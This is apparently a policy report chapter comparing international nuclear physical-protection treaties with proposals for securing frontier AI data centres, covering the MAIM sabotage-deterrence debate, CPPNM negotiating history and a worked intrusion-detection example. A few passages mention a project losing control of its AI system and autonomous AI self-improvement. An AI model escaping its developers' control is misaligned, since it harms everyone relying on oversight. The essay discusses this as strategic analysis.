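# Nuclear physical-protection rules as a precedent for securing AI facilities

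## Why guarding an AI site can alarm a rival

In nuclear policy, physical protection means the guards, barriers, detection, access control and procedures that prevent theft of nuclear material and sabotage of it or of nuclear facilities. Shared international guidance dates from the 1970s, and states adopted a treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in 1979. Governments seldom object when a neighbour guards its reactors well. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no comparable regime, although frontier AI sites (the data centres and laboratories where companies train, store and run the most capable models) have become worth stealing from or attacking. Some strategists think that heavy protection of these sites could provoke an attack.

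A trained AI model is a very large set of learned numbers, called model weights. Producing the weights requires a data centre full of specialised chips, but a thief who gains access to the files can copy them and run the model on other hardware. Theft at a frontier AI site therefore mainly means copying weights, and the owner may not notice because the originals stay in place.

Sabotage covers anything that damages a site or its work, such as malicious code that spoils a training run, a cut power line or a missile. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats clusters of data centres that train and serve military AI as plausible targets, and compares them with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Hardening means preparing a site to survive a state's military or cyber attack, for example by burying it, dispersing its computers or putting air defences around it. Hardening overlaps with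 everyday protection, since good access control slows spies as well as burglars. But a site can be well protected without being much hardened, because armed guards and vetted staff don't stop a missile from finding a large, hot building.

The last term is breakout, which in nuclear affairs means moving quickly from civil capability to a weapon. Applied to AI, it means quickly gaining a decisive lead before rivals can prevent it.

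### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of how one state's precautions alarm another. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer "decrease the security of others", as *The Security Dilemma Revisited* quotes him. This can happen even when no state is aggressive. One state arms itself out of caution, and its neighbour sees the arms but not the motive. The neighbour's response then seems to confirm that the first state was right to be cautious. Jervis called this the spiral model.

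In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether an observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. States have most to fear when attack is easier and the preparations look alike.

A wall that looks harmless under this scheme will look threatening to a rival who suspects that a weapon is being built behind it and that the only way to stop it is to break in before the work is done.

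*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies Jervis's idea to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. In the paper's model, two countries simultaneously choose, without knowing each other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country wins the race to AGI. It receives one payoff, and the loser receives another from adopting the technology once it exists. Both countries' choices affect the odds of being first. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, both are likely to accelerate. They can then end up stuck, because neither can slow down alone without losing out, even though both would gain by slowing together.

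That game does not include security against theft among its choices. But a country that guards its weights well keeps more of its lead. That would tend to widen the gap between A and B, and a wider gap is a stronger reason to hurry.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that AI sites should stay open to attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, an early 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper's central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares strike because the other would strike back.

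Answering critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. The most likely route to such a lead is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. This could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close.

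An American assurance that superintelligence would serve only peaceful ends would not reassure a rival such as Russia. If the project lost control of its system, it would endanger allies and enemies alike. The rival's survival is therefore at risk whether the project succeeds or fails, so it has a reason to stop the work early.

A rival also has the means to disrupt an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres that are too large and too hot to build underground easily, lax security at most laboratories, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. In theory, a state considering a bid for dominance would foresee this and hold back.

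The argument fails if a rival can neither see nor reach a project, because the rival is still just as afraid of it but can no longer stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a regime of this kind is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough ability to sabotage it. It adds that states could deliberately increase both.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call for measures that keep sabotage possible but limited. They want states to make their escalation ladders known, meaning the order in which they would move from covert interference to open force. They also want transparency into data centres, so that a worried government need not rely on espionage alone. Finally, they want data centres to be far from cities. The policy researcher Oscar Delaney explains in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that an attacker could disable a remote site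 with less loss of life and less risk of a wider war.

The advice on hardening is more qualified than its critics sometimes suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise it as avoiding hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which leaves room for some hardening. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of the paper draws the line at least at the extreme case, saying that a state could threaten to disable any project that tried to build a large underground data centre.

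The strategy also calls for protecting AI laboratories. Nonproliferation is one of its three parts, alongside deterrence and competitiveness, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the security of chips and model weights among the nonproliferation levers. These measures are aimed at rogue actors, above all terrorists who might use a stolen model to make a pathogen or attack infrastructure. The strategy therefore favours protection against rogue actors while relying on a rival great power's ability to get through it.

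A laboratory could perhaps set its defences at a level that stops criminals but not a major intelligence service. Delaney therefore advises anyone who wants MAIM to hold against using the top level of the five-level AI security scale devised by the research organisation RAND. But a gap left for one state is open to any other state with the same skills. Every owner would also have to judge correctly, year after year, what criminals cannot yet do.

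### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Many of the paper's critics accept that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous but doubt that threats of sabotage would restrain it. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features they think made MAD work. They find four missing for AI: a clear red line, a clear view of the approaching danger, clear attribution of attacks, and a shared understanding of the rules. They rate the other three as uncertain: whether the means of striking back would survive, whether a strike would succeed, and whether the AI would stay under control. AI progress comes in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable.

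The saboteur also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state that gives up its programme under threat loses about as much as one whose programme is wrecked by a rival. If so, a threatened state may as well continue and hope that the rival doesn't attack.

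*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would mostly delay an AI project. If someone corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to the last clean version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In tabletop exercises about an AI race, players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. MIRI concedes that the sample is small.

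The same essay objects to using fully automated AI research as the red line. That point is so close to a decisive advantage that the "breakout" distance is extremely short, and a rival would need almost perfect monitoring to react in time. Relying on the threat of sabotage is also circular, because the threat is supposed to win transparency, yet a state needs transparency to know when to carry it out. MIRI would rather draw lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where there are things outsiders can count.

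*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat works only on leaders who already believe in it. It also predicts that any such regime will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a rival has to watch.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered several of these critics in September 2025. They argue that comparisons with MAD are mostly misplaced because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A state sabotages a project because it looks like an imminent threat, so the strategy does not depend on surviving a first strike. Attribution matters little, since an anonymous attack sets a project back just as far. Red lines can stay partly vague, as they do for cyberattacks on power grids, and states can clarify them by talking. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves enough time to act.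 They regard the danger of war over bad intelligence as a feature of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

The reply seems right about retaliation and attribution. It answers the point about delay less well and partly accepts it, since the stated aim is to hold off destabilising projects "for some years" until states can move to something easier to verify. That makes MAIM a temporary measure, which is a smaller claim than a lasting balance like the nuclear one, and much then depends on whatever verification follows.

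Delaney, reviewing the debate, roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, and he treats the three steps as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected Washington to escalate. But a sabotage campaign large enough to cause a six-month delay needs only the first two steps, which multiply to about 42%, high enough for anyone designing security for an AI site to take seriously.

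### Whether weakness is safer than strength

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* challenges MAIM more directly, treating vulnerability to sabotage as a danger rather than a source of stability. A country that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked can then block the attack, so vulnerability gives each side a reason to move faster. Each government would watch the other's progress for signs that superintelligence was near, and Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a hair-trigger balance in which a misreading could start a war. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

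He draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War to the MAIM analogy. He argues that peace held because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and that a regime of standing threats to pre-empt reverses that logic. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to back the promise with hidden and dispersed facilities, active defences, hardened targets and spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

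Mazarr's case relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If he is right, a buried data centre is mostly insurance, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, it could be where a state achieves that dominance. The two camps would then interpret the same construction site in opposite ways, which is an example of the security dilemma. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival which hardens its project while dismissing demands for transparency and negotiation gives "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. A government that followed Mazarr's advice on concealment could therefore appear to confirm intentions it does not have.

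Their wording leaves room for an exception, though. They count hardening as proof of hostility when the state also refuses to talk or to show anything. They do not discuss a state that hardens its sites to a standard its rivals helped write and lets those rivals check that it has done so.

Better security against theft can also alarm a rival. If any capable state can steal a new model, no state keeps its lead for long, and the others have less reason to fear it. Wildeford and Delaney observe that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. MAIM's defender in the replies to their essay counts stealing weights as a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between states. If theft is no longer possible, being first becomes more valuable and the states that are behind have less hope of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI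 industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

This argument has force, but it is weaker than it seems. If poor security made racing unprofitable, companies should be reluctant to invest while their models are so easy to steal. They are not reluctant, and Abraham and colleagues cite a projection of $200 billion a year in private AI investment. A stolen model may also reach terrorists, whom everyone in this debate wants to keep out. And a state that forgoes top-level security for the sake of stability cannot be sure that its rival is doing the same.

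Governments have so far settled little of this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that no office in the United States is yet responsible for extending deterrence policy to threats against AI. The competing proposals, to leave AI sites exposed or to fortify them, mostly treat protection as something each state decides alone. States have agreed on rules for protecting nuclear sites, and that experience raises two questions for AI. Could agreed rules make a guarded frontier data centre no more alarming to rivals than a guarded reactor? And could the same rules reveal which state is preparing a breakout, or would they give that state an acceptable reason to fortify its sites?

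## How physical protection became a treaty obligation

The international rules for guarding nuclear sites began as technical advice. In 1972 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that it stays peaceful, convened experts to recommend ways of protecting nuclear material. It published a revised version of the recommendations in 1975 as INFCIRC/225, which states were free to ignore. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material made some protections legally binding, mainly for shipments between countries. A 2005 amendment, which took effect in 2016, added a general duty for states to protect civil nuclear material and plants within their own borders.

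The IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1982), which collects the official record of the first negotiation, includes a resolution that the Agency's member states passed in September 1975. The resolution cited the rapid spread of nuclear power and the dangers of theft, vandalism, terrorism and hijacking. It urged every member to review its protection and asked for more cooperation on shared problems, such as transfers between countries. But it placed responsibility for physical protection on each state's own authorities, and that reservation shaped the rules that followed.

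### Conditions of sale

Well before any treaty took effect, the advice could be binding on countries that bought reactors or fuel. In early 1978 the Agency circulated export guidelines, INFCIRC/254, that a group of supplier countries had agreed on. The guidelines made certain levels of physical protection a condition of supply.

The Philippines was then negotiating to buy nuclear material for its first reactor. According to its delegate in the IAEA record, the agreement required protection that met the Agency's recommendations. If the buyer seriously failed to comply, the seller could suspend or cancel shipments and demand corrections. If the buyer didn't make them, the seller could require it to return the material, and would pay current prices for it. The delegate complained that bilateral deals were making the recommendations compulsory, and asked who would decide whether a buyer had complied.

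Argentina wanted to know whether a convention would satisfy the suppliers. Its delegate said the negotiation would be largely a waste of time if every export still needed a separate agreement on security. Yugoslavia, which was already applying INFCIRC/225 at its first nuclear power plant, rejected any extra bilateral conditions. Australia, by contrast, said nuclear trade could proceed only with assurances about physical security, both in transit and inside the buyer's country.

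A treaty offered importing states some hope of a single standard in place of whatever each supplier chose to demand. Suppliers still had considerable influence on that standard. When delegates adopted the Convention's table, which sorts nuclear materials into three categories by type and quantity, the chairman told them that it came from the suppliers' guidelines.

### Why the first treaty stopped at transport

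The United States had wanted a broader treaty. Its 1977 draft covered all civil nuclear material, facilities and transports. It would have required each party to take appropriate measures to prevent the loss or theft of, misuse of, or damage to material anywhere under its control. The draft described INFCIRC/225 as a useful basis for designing protection but did not make it mandatory. The draft excluded everything used for military purposes, including fuel for nuclear submarines.

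When governments met in Vienna that autumn, the chairman identified two camps. One wanted to protect nuclear material and facilities wherever they were, and the other wanted a treaty limited to international transport. The division cut across Cold War alliances. The Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia favoured broad coverage, as did the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. France, Belgium, Brazil and India preferred the narrow version.

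Members of the narrower camp set out several objections in statements that the IAEA published. Brazil expected legal and perhaps constitutional difficulties, because the treaty would cover matters its own law already regulated. France thought the negotiators would get stuck defining the facilities to be protected. It also argued that protective measures work partly because outsiders don't know the details.

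India had a more fundamental objection to covering domestic protection. It argued that verification by an outside agency would expose a state's security system, but that without verification a domestic obligation would probably be of little value. India also feared that a broad treaty would attract few members. This would weaken it where it was most needed, in international transport, because a shipment may pass through many countries between sender and receiver.

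Transport was easier to agree on because no single state controls the whole journey. A government that considered its reactors a domestic matter still needed to know who would guard a cargo after it crossed the border. The IAEA Bulletin (1985) later made the same distinction, describing physical protection as "entirely within the domestic jurisdiction of States" while noting that international shipments required concerted action.

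Money was another obstacle. Egypt proposed a special fund, financed mostly by the richest countries, to help developing states meet the treaty's costs. Many delegations sympathised, but some warned that pressing the proposal would prevent agreement at that meeting. They asked the Agency to study whether a voluntary fund was feasible.

Forty states worked out the main compromise at an informal meeting in September 1978. Binding protection levels would apply only to civil material in international transport, while the rules on criminal offences, extradition and help in recovering stolen material would also cover civil material at home. A review conference would consider extending the treaty's scope within five years of its entry into force. The compromise did not provide for Agency verification of national protection, a possibility that delegations had listed as an open issue in April.

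The Netherlands, Austria, Italy and Australia accepted the result, though it was less than they wanted, and Italy said it was counting on the review conference to go further. Belgium insisted that the treaty was not a first step towards anything broader. Spain, which had missed the September meeting, called the drafting of the resulting article on scope "bizarre in the extreme" because the second paragraph seemed to cancel the first.

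By the end, 58 states had taken part, together with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which supervises nuclear materials for its members. They adopted the Convention on 26 October 1979. Its central rule barred states from exporting nuclear material, or allowing its export, without assurances that it would have specified protection in transit. For the most dangerous category, which includes two kilograms or more of fresh plutonium, this meant constant surveillance by escorts in close contact with forces that could respond to an attack. Delegates had suggested requiring from 10 to 35 ratifications for the Convention to take effect, and settled on 21. It entered into force on 8 February 1987.

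### The Amendment and its long wait

The 1979 text of the Convention set a protection standard for a consignment of plutonium crossing a border, but not for the store it came from. By 1999 concern about this gap was strong enough for governments to consider changing the Convention. A group of experts began meeting in 2001 and had a draft by 2003. Austria and 24 other states formally proposed amendments in 2004. On 8 July 2005, a conference attended by 88 states and Euratom adopted the Amendment by consensus.

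Although states had agreed to the Amendment by consensus, it could become law only after two-thirds of the parties to the Convention ratified it. In 2005 that meant 75 ratifications, but the requirement rose as more countries joined the Convention. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) counted 118 parties besides Euratom, and by 2014 about 100 ratifications were needed. Every three countries that joined the Convention without ratifying the Amendment raised the requirement by two, so a campaign to bring more states into the Convention delayed the Amendment.

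The Amendment also required governments to create new criminal offences and to have a regulator with real powers over nuclear security. The United States Senate approved the Amendment in 2008, but the country ratified it only in 2015, after Congress had passed the necessary criminal legislation. Disagreement over the principle did not cause the delay, which suggests that a security treaty may not keep pace with a fast-moving technology even when it has support.

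At four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, national leaders made commitments about nuclear security and repeatedly called on states to ratify the Amendment. This helped to secure the remaining ratifications. The last summit closed in Washington on 1 April 2016. A week later the number of ratifications reached the threshold, and the Amendment entered into force on 8 May.

Other instruments had partly filled the gap in the meantime. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to maintain appropriate and effective physical protection for materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution binds even states that never joined the Convention, but it does not define "effective". The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, adopted in 2005, deals mainly with criminal law. It covers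 radioactive material more broadly and requires states to criminalize terrorist use of such material or of nuclear devices.

The parties to the amended Convention held their first review conference in Vienna in 2022 and concluded that the text remained adequate. A majority of the parties can call for further conferences, held at least five years apart.

By October 2018 the Convention had 157 states and Euratom as parties, and membership has since passed 160. About 130 states had accepted the Amendment by the 2022 conference. A state that accepts only the original Convention has no treaty duty to guard its domestic material to any particular level. Iran and North Korea have joined neither, although they attended the September 1978 consultations that produced the transport compromise.

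### What the amended text requires

The core of the amended Convention is Article 2A, set out in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005). It requires each party to establish, implement and maintain an "appropriate physical protection regime" for civil nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction. The regime must aim to protect material against theft, find and where appropriate recover missing or stolen material, protect material and facilities against sabotage, and limit the radiological consequences of sabotage.

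A state must have laws and regulations on physical protection and an authority to implement them. It must also apply twelve Fundamental Principles, labelled A to L.

Several principles concern how a state organises protection. Each state is entirely responsible for protection within its borders (A). It remains responsible for material it sends abroad until another state properly takes over (B). Its legal framework should include licensing, inspections and effective penalties (C). Its regulator should have enough authority, money and staff, and should be effectively independent of bodies that promote or use nuclear energy (D).

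Operators, such as companies that run reactors, have prime responsibility for implementing protection (E). Every organisation involved should give due priority to security culture, which means that staff take security seriously and managers support them (F). Quality assurance programmes should give confidence that protection measures meet their specified requirements (J).

The amount of protection depends on the state's current evaluation of the threat (G). Under the graded approach, it also depends on how attractive the material is to a thief and how much harm could follow from theft or sabotage (H). Defence in depth means using several layers, including barriers, staff and procedures, each of which an attacker has to defeat or get around (I). Operators and authorities should prepare and practise plans for responding to an attack or theft (K), and the state should keep secret any information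 that would help an attacker (L).

The text requires parties to apply these principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The duty to have a protection regime, laws and a competent authority is set out in separate paragraphs without that qualification, but the phrase leaves each state a great deal of room to decide how good its regime should be. A poor country could plausibly argue that an expensive barrier was impracticable, and a rich one could say the same about an inconvenient reform. The principles also mostly use "should". A state may exempt material if it reasonably decides that the quantity, nature and likely consequences don't justify a full regime, although it should still manage that material prudently.

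Article 5 adds duties towards other countries. Each party must name a point of contact. After a theft or a credible threat of one, it must take appropriate steps to inform the states that appear to be concerned. When a state asks for help, parties must cooperate as far as feasible in recovering and protecting the material. These provisions build on the 1979 text, but the duties concerning sabotage are new.

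If a government knows of a credible threat to a nuclear facility in another country, it must decide how to warn that country as soon as possible. If sabotage occurs on its own territory, it must take steps to inform states likely to suffer radiological effects. A state asked for help after sabotage or a threat doesn't have to provide it, but must promptly say whether it can and on what terms.

Parties must consult, as appropriate, to obtain guidance on protecting international shipments (the treaty says "shall"), but consulting about domestic protection is optional ("may"). Article 6 also allows a state to withhold information if disclosure would breach its own law or endanger its security.

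The Convention requires states to punish certain acts under national law. These include theft, robbery, embezzlement and fraud involving nuclear material, as well as unauthorised possession or use that causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. The Amendment added smuggling and sabotage of nuclear facilities, and extended the existing offences to cover substantial environmental damage. States must also punish threats, attempts and participation. The Amendment extended this to people who organise an offence or knowingly contribute to one.

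A state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite that person or submit the case for prosecution. It cannot refuse extradition solely because the suspect had political motives, but it can refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to persecute the suspect for their race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinions.

None of this applies to nuclear material that a state uses or retains for military purposes, or to a facility containing it. Article 2(4) leaves certain activities of armed forces to other rules of international law. The preamble says that states with military material are responsible for protecting it effectively and expresses the understanding that they do so stringently, but it provides no way for the other parties to check.

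### Why states accepted the duty

The negotiating record can't fully explain why states accepted a domestic obligation in 2005, because it ends in 1979, when they declined to create one. Its summaries of debates also mostly omit who made each point. The signed statements are more useful because they show what governments feared and refused, and readers can compare those refusals with the text governments later adopted.

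Governments saw terrorists and criminals as a common enemy. In the IAEA record, the Soviet delegate described the proposed convention as an instrument against terrorism at nuclear facilities, and West Germany wanted protection against "subnational attacks". Japan said the purpose was to stop groups such as terrorists from making nuclear explosives. It suggested leaving out low-enriched uranium because such groups were very unlikely to have the equipment to enrich it further.

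But the states that resisted a domestic duty shared this fear. Argentina spoke of theft and sabotage for extortion or terrorism, and India worried about lost and stolen material. The fear brought them to the negotiation but did not persuade them to accept international rules at home. The threat of terrorism was probably a stronger argument for such rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Amendment's preamble refers to a worldwide escalation of terrorism, and the new provisions on sabotage fit that concern.

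Australia was unusual in suggesting that a government might misuse uranium stolen in transit, and it mentioned a recent alleged case. Otherwise the delegates had private groups in mind. Their reasoning therefore applies less well to AI, because rival states are among the most capable potential thieves of model weights. Two governments can readily cooperate against a terrorist group that threatens both, but they have less reason to cooperate when each suspects the other of theft.

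Governments had a reason to care about one another's nuclear security because the harm could cross borders. The American delegate argued that stolen nuclear material threatened the whole world, and Japan said that other states could not be indifferent to how well a government protected its material. Switzerland warned that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Article 5 of the amended treaty reflects this concern most directly, since it requires states to warn any country that radiation may reach.

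Yet this argument had failed in 1978. Belgium and Brazil did not deny that nuclear theft was an international danger, but they held that protecting domestic facilities was a matter for the state concerned. Cross-border harm explains why a neighbour might ask for better security, but a government would need some other reason to agree.

The best explanation in the record for why states eventually accepted the obligation is that it left each of them in control. Almost every objection to the broad draft concerned sovereignty, secrecy or outside judgement, and the Amendment addresses each of these. Article 2 and Principle A both place responsibility "entirely" with the state. The Amendment also protects confidential information, makes consultation about domestic security voluntary and provides for no international inspection. Of the two options in India's dilemma, states chose a duty that outsiders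 could not verify, despite India's warning that such a duty might have little value.

States have been just as careful about letting an international tribunal decide whether they have met their obligations to protect nuclear material. The Convention provides for disputes to go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a party can opt out when it joins. Around forty have done so, including China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan. Russia withdrew its opt-out in 2007.

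Many states also had less to change than the treaty's wording might suggest. Brazil said in 1978 that its law already went somewhat beyond INFCIRC/225. Romania had based its national standards on the same document, and the Philippine supply agreement required compliance with its recommendations. By the time the domestic duty became law, advice, national regulation and conditions of sale had been moving states toward similar requirements for decades. This suggests a fifth reason for accepting the treaty: refusing it would not have freed some states from the requirements.

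The military exclusion mattered most to the nuclear powers. France told the negotiators that extending the Convention to military material would have been unacceptable. The Soviet Union supported protecting every kind of civil facility, but it entered a reservation even to a statement in the preamble that military material should be adequately protected. The American draft had exempted military uses from the start. These states could therefore support strict rules for reactors without opening their weapons stores to scrutiny or giving up any military advantage.

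Many other countries, however, saw the exclusion of military material as a defect in the treaty. India pointed out that civil material was only a small fraction of the total, and that stolen material was equally dangerous whatever its original purpose. Argentina thought it absurd that a theft from a power station would trigger international cooperation while a theft from a military installation would not. The wish to keep military options intact helps explain why the rival powers agreed to the treaty, but not why states that had wanted military material included also agreed. For those states, the wish to protect sovereignty fits the record better.

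The general statements from the 1977 and 1978 sessions contain no complaint that another country's guards would make its nuclear plants harder to attack or help it hide a weapons programme. This is only weak evidence that nobody had the thought, but the lack of complaints has a likely explanation. Guards at a civil plant were little obstacle to an air force, and the Agency had a separate system of declarations and inspections, called safeguards, to check that material had not gone into weapons. A rival that worried about the purpose of a guarded plant could look to safeguards for an answer. Japan's delegate urged the meeting not to confuse protection against terrorists with the closely related problem of states acquiring the bomb.

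## How nuclear protection levels are set, tested and reviewed

The amended Convention obliges each state to protect its civil nuclear material but leaves details such as the height of fences and the number of guards to national regulators. Many of them start from the IAEA's INFCIRC/225. Its current edition, Revision 5, is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). Lackner (2025), *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, counts it as the fifth revision since 1975. The IAEA's plan for the next edition, *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), notes that many states refer to INFCIRC/225 in their laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporters behind the 1978 guidelines, also uses it to decide whether a buyer's protection is adequate.

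Suppose a company runs a plant that turns plutonium into reactor fuel and keeps 40 kilograms of plutonium, as oxide powder, in a vault.

### Who might attack, and what they could take

Before the company can choose its security measures, the government has to decide who might try to get past them. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a 2018 guide to applying Revision 5, describes the procedure. One authority gathers what the intelligence services, police, armed forces and customs know about people who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. It then writes a threat assessment covering their motives, intentions and capabilities, including those of insiders and hackers.

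For the most dangerous material, and for plants where sabotage could release a lot of radiation, the state should also write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that the site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, tools and inside help. The United States publishes an outline of its version. American operators must expect well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may arrive in several groups, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an employee. The government keeps the number of attackers secret.

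A design basis threat is partly a decision about how to split the cost of defending a plant between its operator and the state. A government may believe that a hundred armed people could attack the plant, yet write a much smaller group into the design basis threat because it expects the police or army to deal with the larger one. Two states with the same intelligence could therefore set different standards while both following the recommendations.

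The government also has to consider what thieves could take. Annex II of the Convention sets the thresholds for its three categories of material. The table gives the thresholds for fresh material, which has not been in a reactor. For uranium, only the weight of the isotope uranium-235 counts toward the threshold.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
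| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10% or more, but under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above its natural level, but under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The imaginary plant holds 40 kilograms of plutonium, twenty times the Category I threshold, so it needs the strictest protection under the graded approach.

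Fixed thresholds are easy to apply but have some odd effects. Uranium enriched to 19.75% never reaches Category I, even if a site holds tonnes of it. This mattered less when few reactors used such fuel, but several new designs need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, which the industry calls high-assay low-enriched uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, wants the next edition to define this fuel and explain how to protect it. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) suggests that regulators and operators first study together how useful each form of the fuel would be to a thief.

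Another rule lets a state place highly radioactive material one category lower, because anyone who handled it without shielding would receive a dangerous dose within hours. This reasoning assumes that the thief wants to survive. According to the IAEA, doubts about this "self-protection" were among the reasons for writing Revision 5.

### Detection, delay and response

The operator uses the threat and the category to work out what its defences must achieve. Under Revision 5, the vault should be in an inner area with its own access controls. That area sits inside a larger one with a barrier and alarms, which is itself inside a zone that only authorised people may enter.

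Sensors and guards in each layer detect intruders. Walls, doors and fences then delay them while a response force travels to the site or across it. Delay can also help as intruders leave, and *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, training material from a workshop on Revision 5, defines access delay as covering both entry and exit.

Stopping attackers on their way out helps mainly against theft. The IAEA describes a containment strategy, in which the response force lets attackers reach the material but stops them from carrying it past a certain boundary. This does not work against saboteurs, who can do their damage at the target. The force must keep them from reaching it or interrupt them before they finish.

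The alarm must always come early enough for the guards to stop the attackers before they finish. Someone must first confirm on camera that it is real, and the response force must then arm itself, travel and take up position. Security engineers therefore count a detection only if the attackers still face a delay longer than the response time.

Suppose the attackers' route to the vault passes three sensors, and the response force needs 240 seconds after an alarm. All figures in this example are invented.

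| Sensor | Chance of detection | Delay still ahead | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 0.5 | 600 seconds | Yes, with 360 seconds to spare |
| Building door | 0.7 | 300 seconds | Yes, with 60 seconds to spare |
| Vault | 0.9 | 90 seconds | No, 150 seconds too late |

The fence sensor misses the attackers 50% of the time, and the door sensor misses them 30% of the time. If the two work independently, the probability that the attackers get past both unnoticed is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability of interruption, meaning that the guards arrive in time, is therefore 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The vault sensor is the most reliable of the three, but it does not add to this probability. Including it by mistake would give 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.985, which overstates the site's protection.

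The guards also have to defeat the attackers. If they would do so 80% of the time against the design basis threat, the site's probability of stopping the attack is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.

Fairly small changes in response time or delay can greatly change the chance of interruption. If the response force moves to a more distant base and needs 320 seconds to arrive, the door sensor no longer counts and the chance falls to 0.5. If the force can arrive in 80 seconds, all three sensors count and the chance rises to 0.985. The company could also reach 0.985 by adding a little over 150 seconds of delay between the vault sensor and the plutonium. A stronger wall outside the first sensor would not help, because nobody would know the attackers were there. Under the IAEA guide, an operator may have short delays if its response is fast enough.

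The calculation covers a single route, so analysts repeat it for every plausible way in and rate the site by its weakest route. They also assume that competent attackers know roughly how the system works, and would therefore try to avoid detection until the guards could no longer arrive in time, then put speed ahead of stealth.

The answer looks more precise than it is. The 0.7 for the door sensor comes from tests in particular conditions, against people pretending to be burglars. The sensors may not be independent, since one power cut could disable both. The chance of winning the fight also depends on the number of attackers in the design basis threat. If the government doubles that number, the plant gets a worse score even though its security hasn't changed.

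### Licences, inspections and mock attacks

The operator describes its defences in a security plan. The IAEA recommends that the regulator approve this plan before any nuclear material enters the plant, and that the licence require the operator to follow it. A regulator that finds a weakness can withhold the licence or set a deadline for fixing it. It can also suspend or revoke the licence later.

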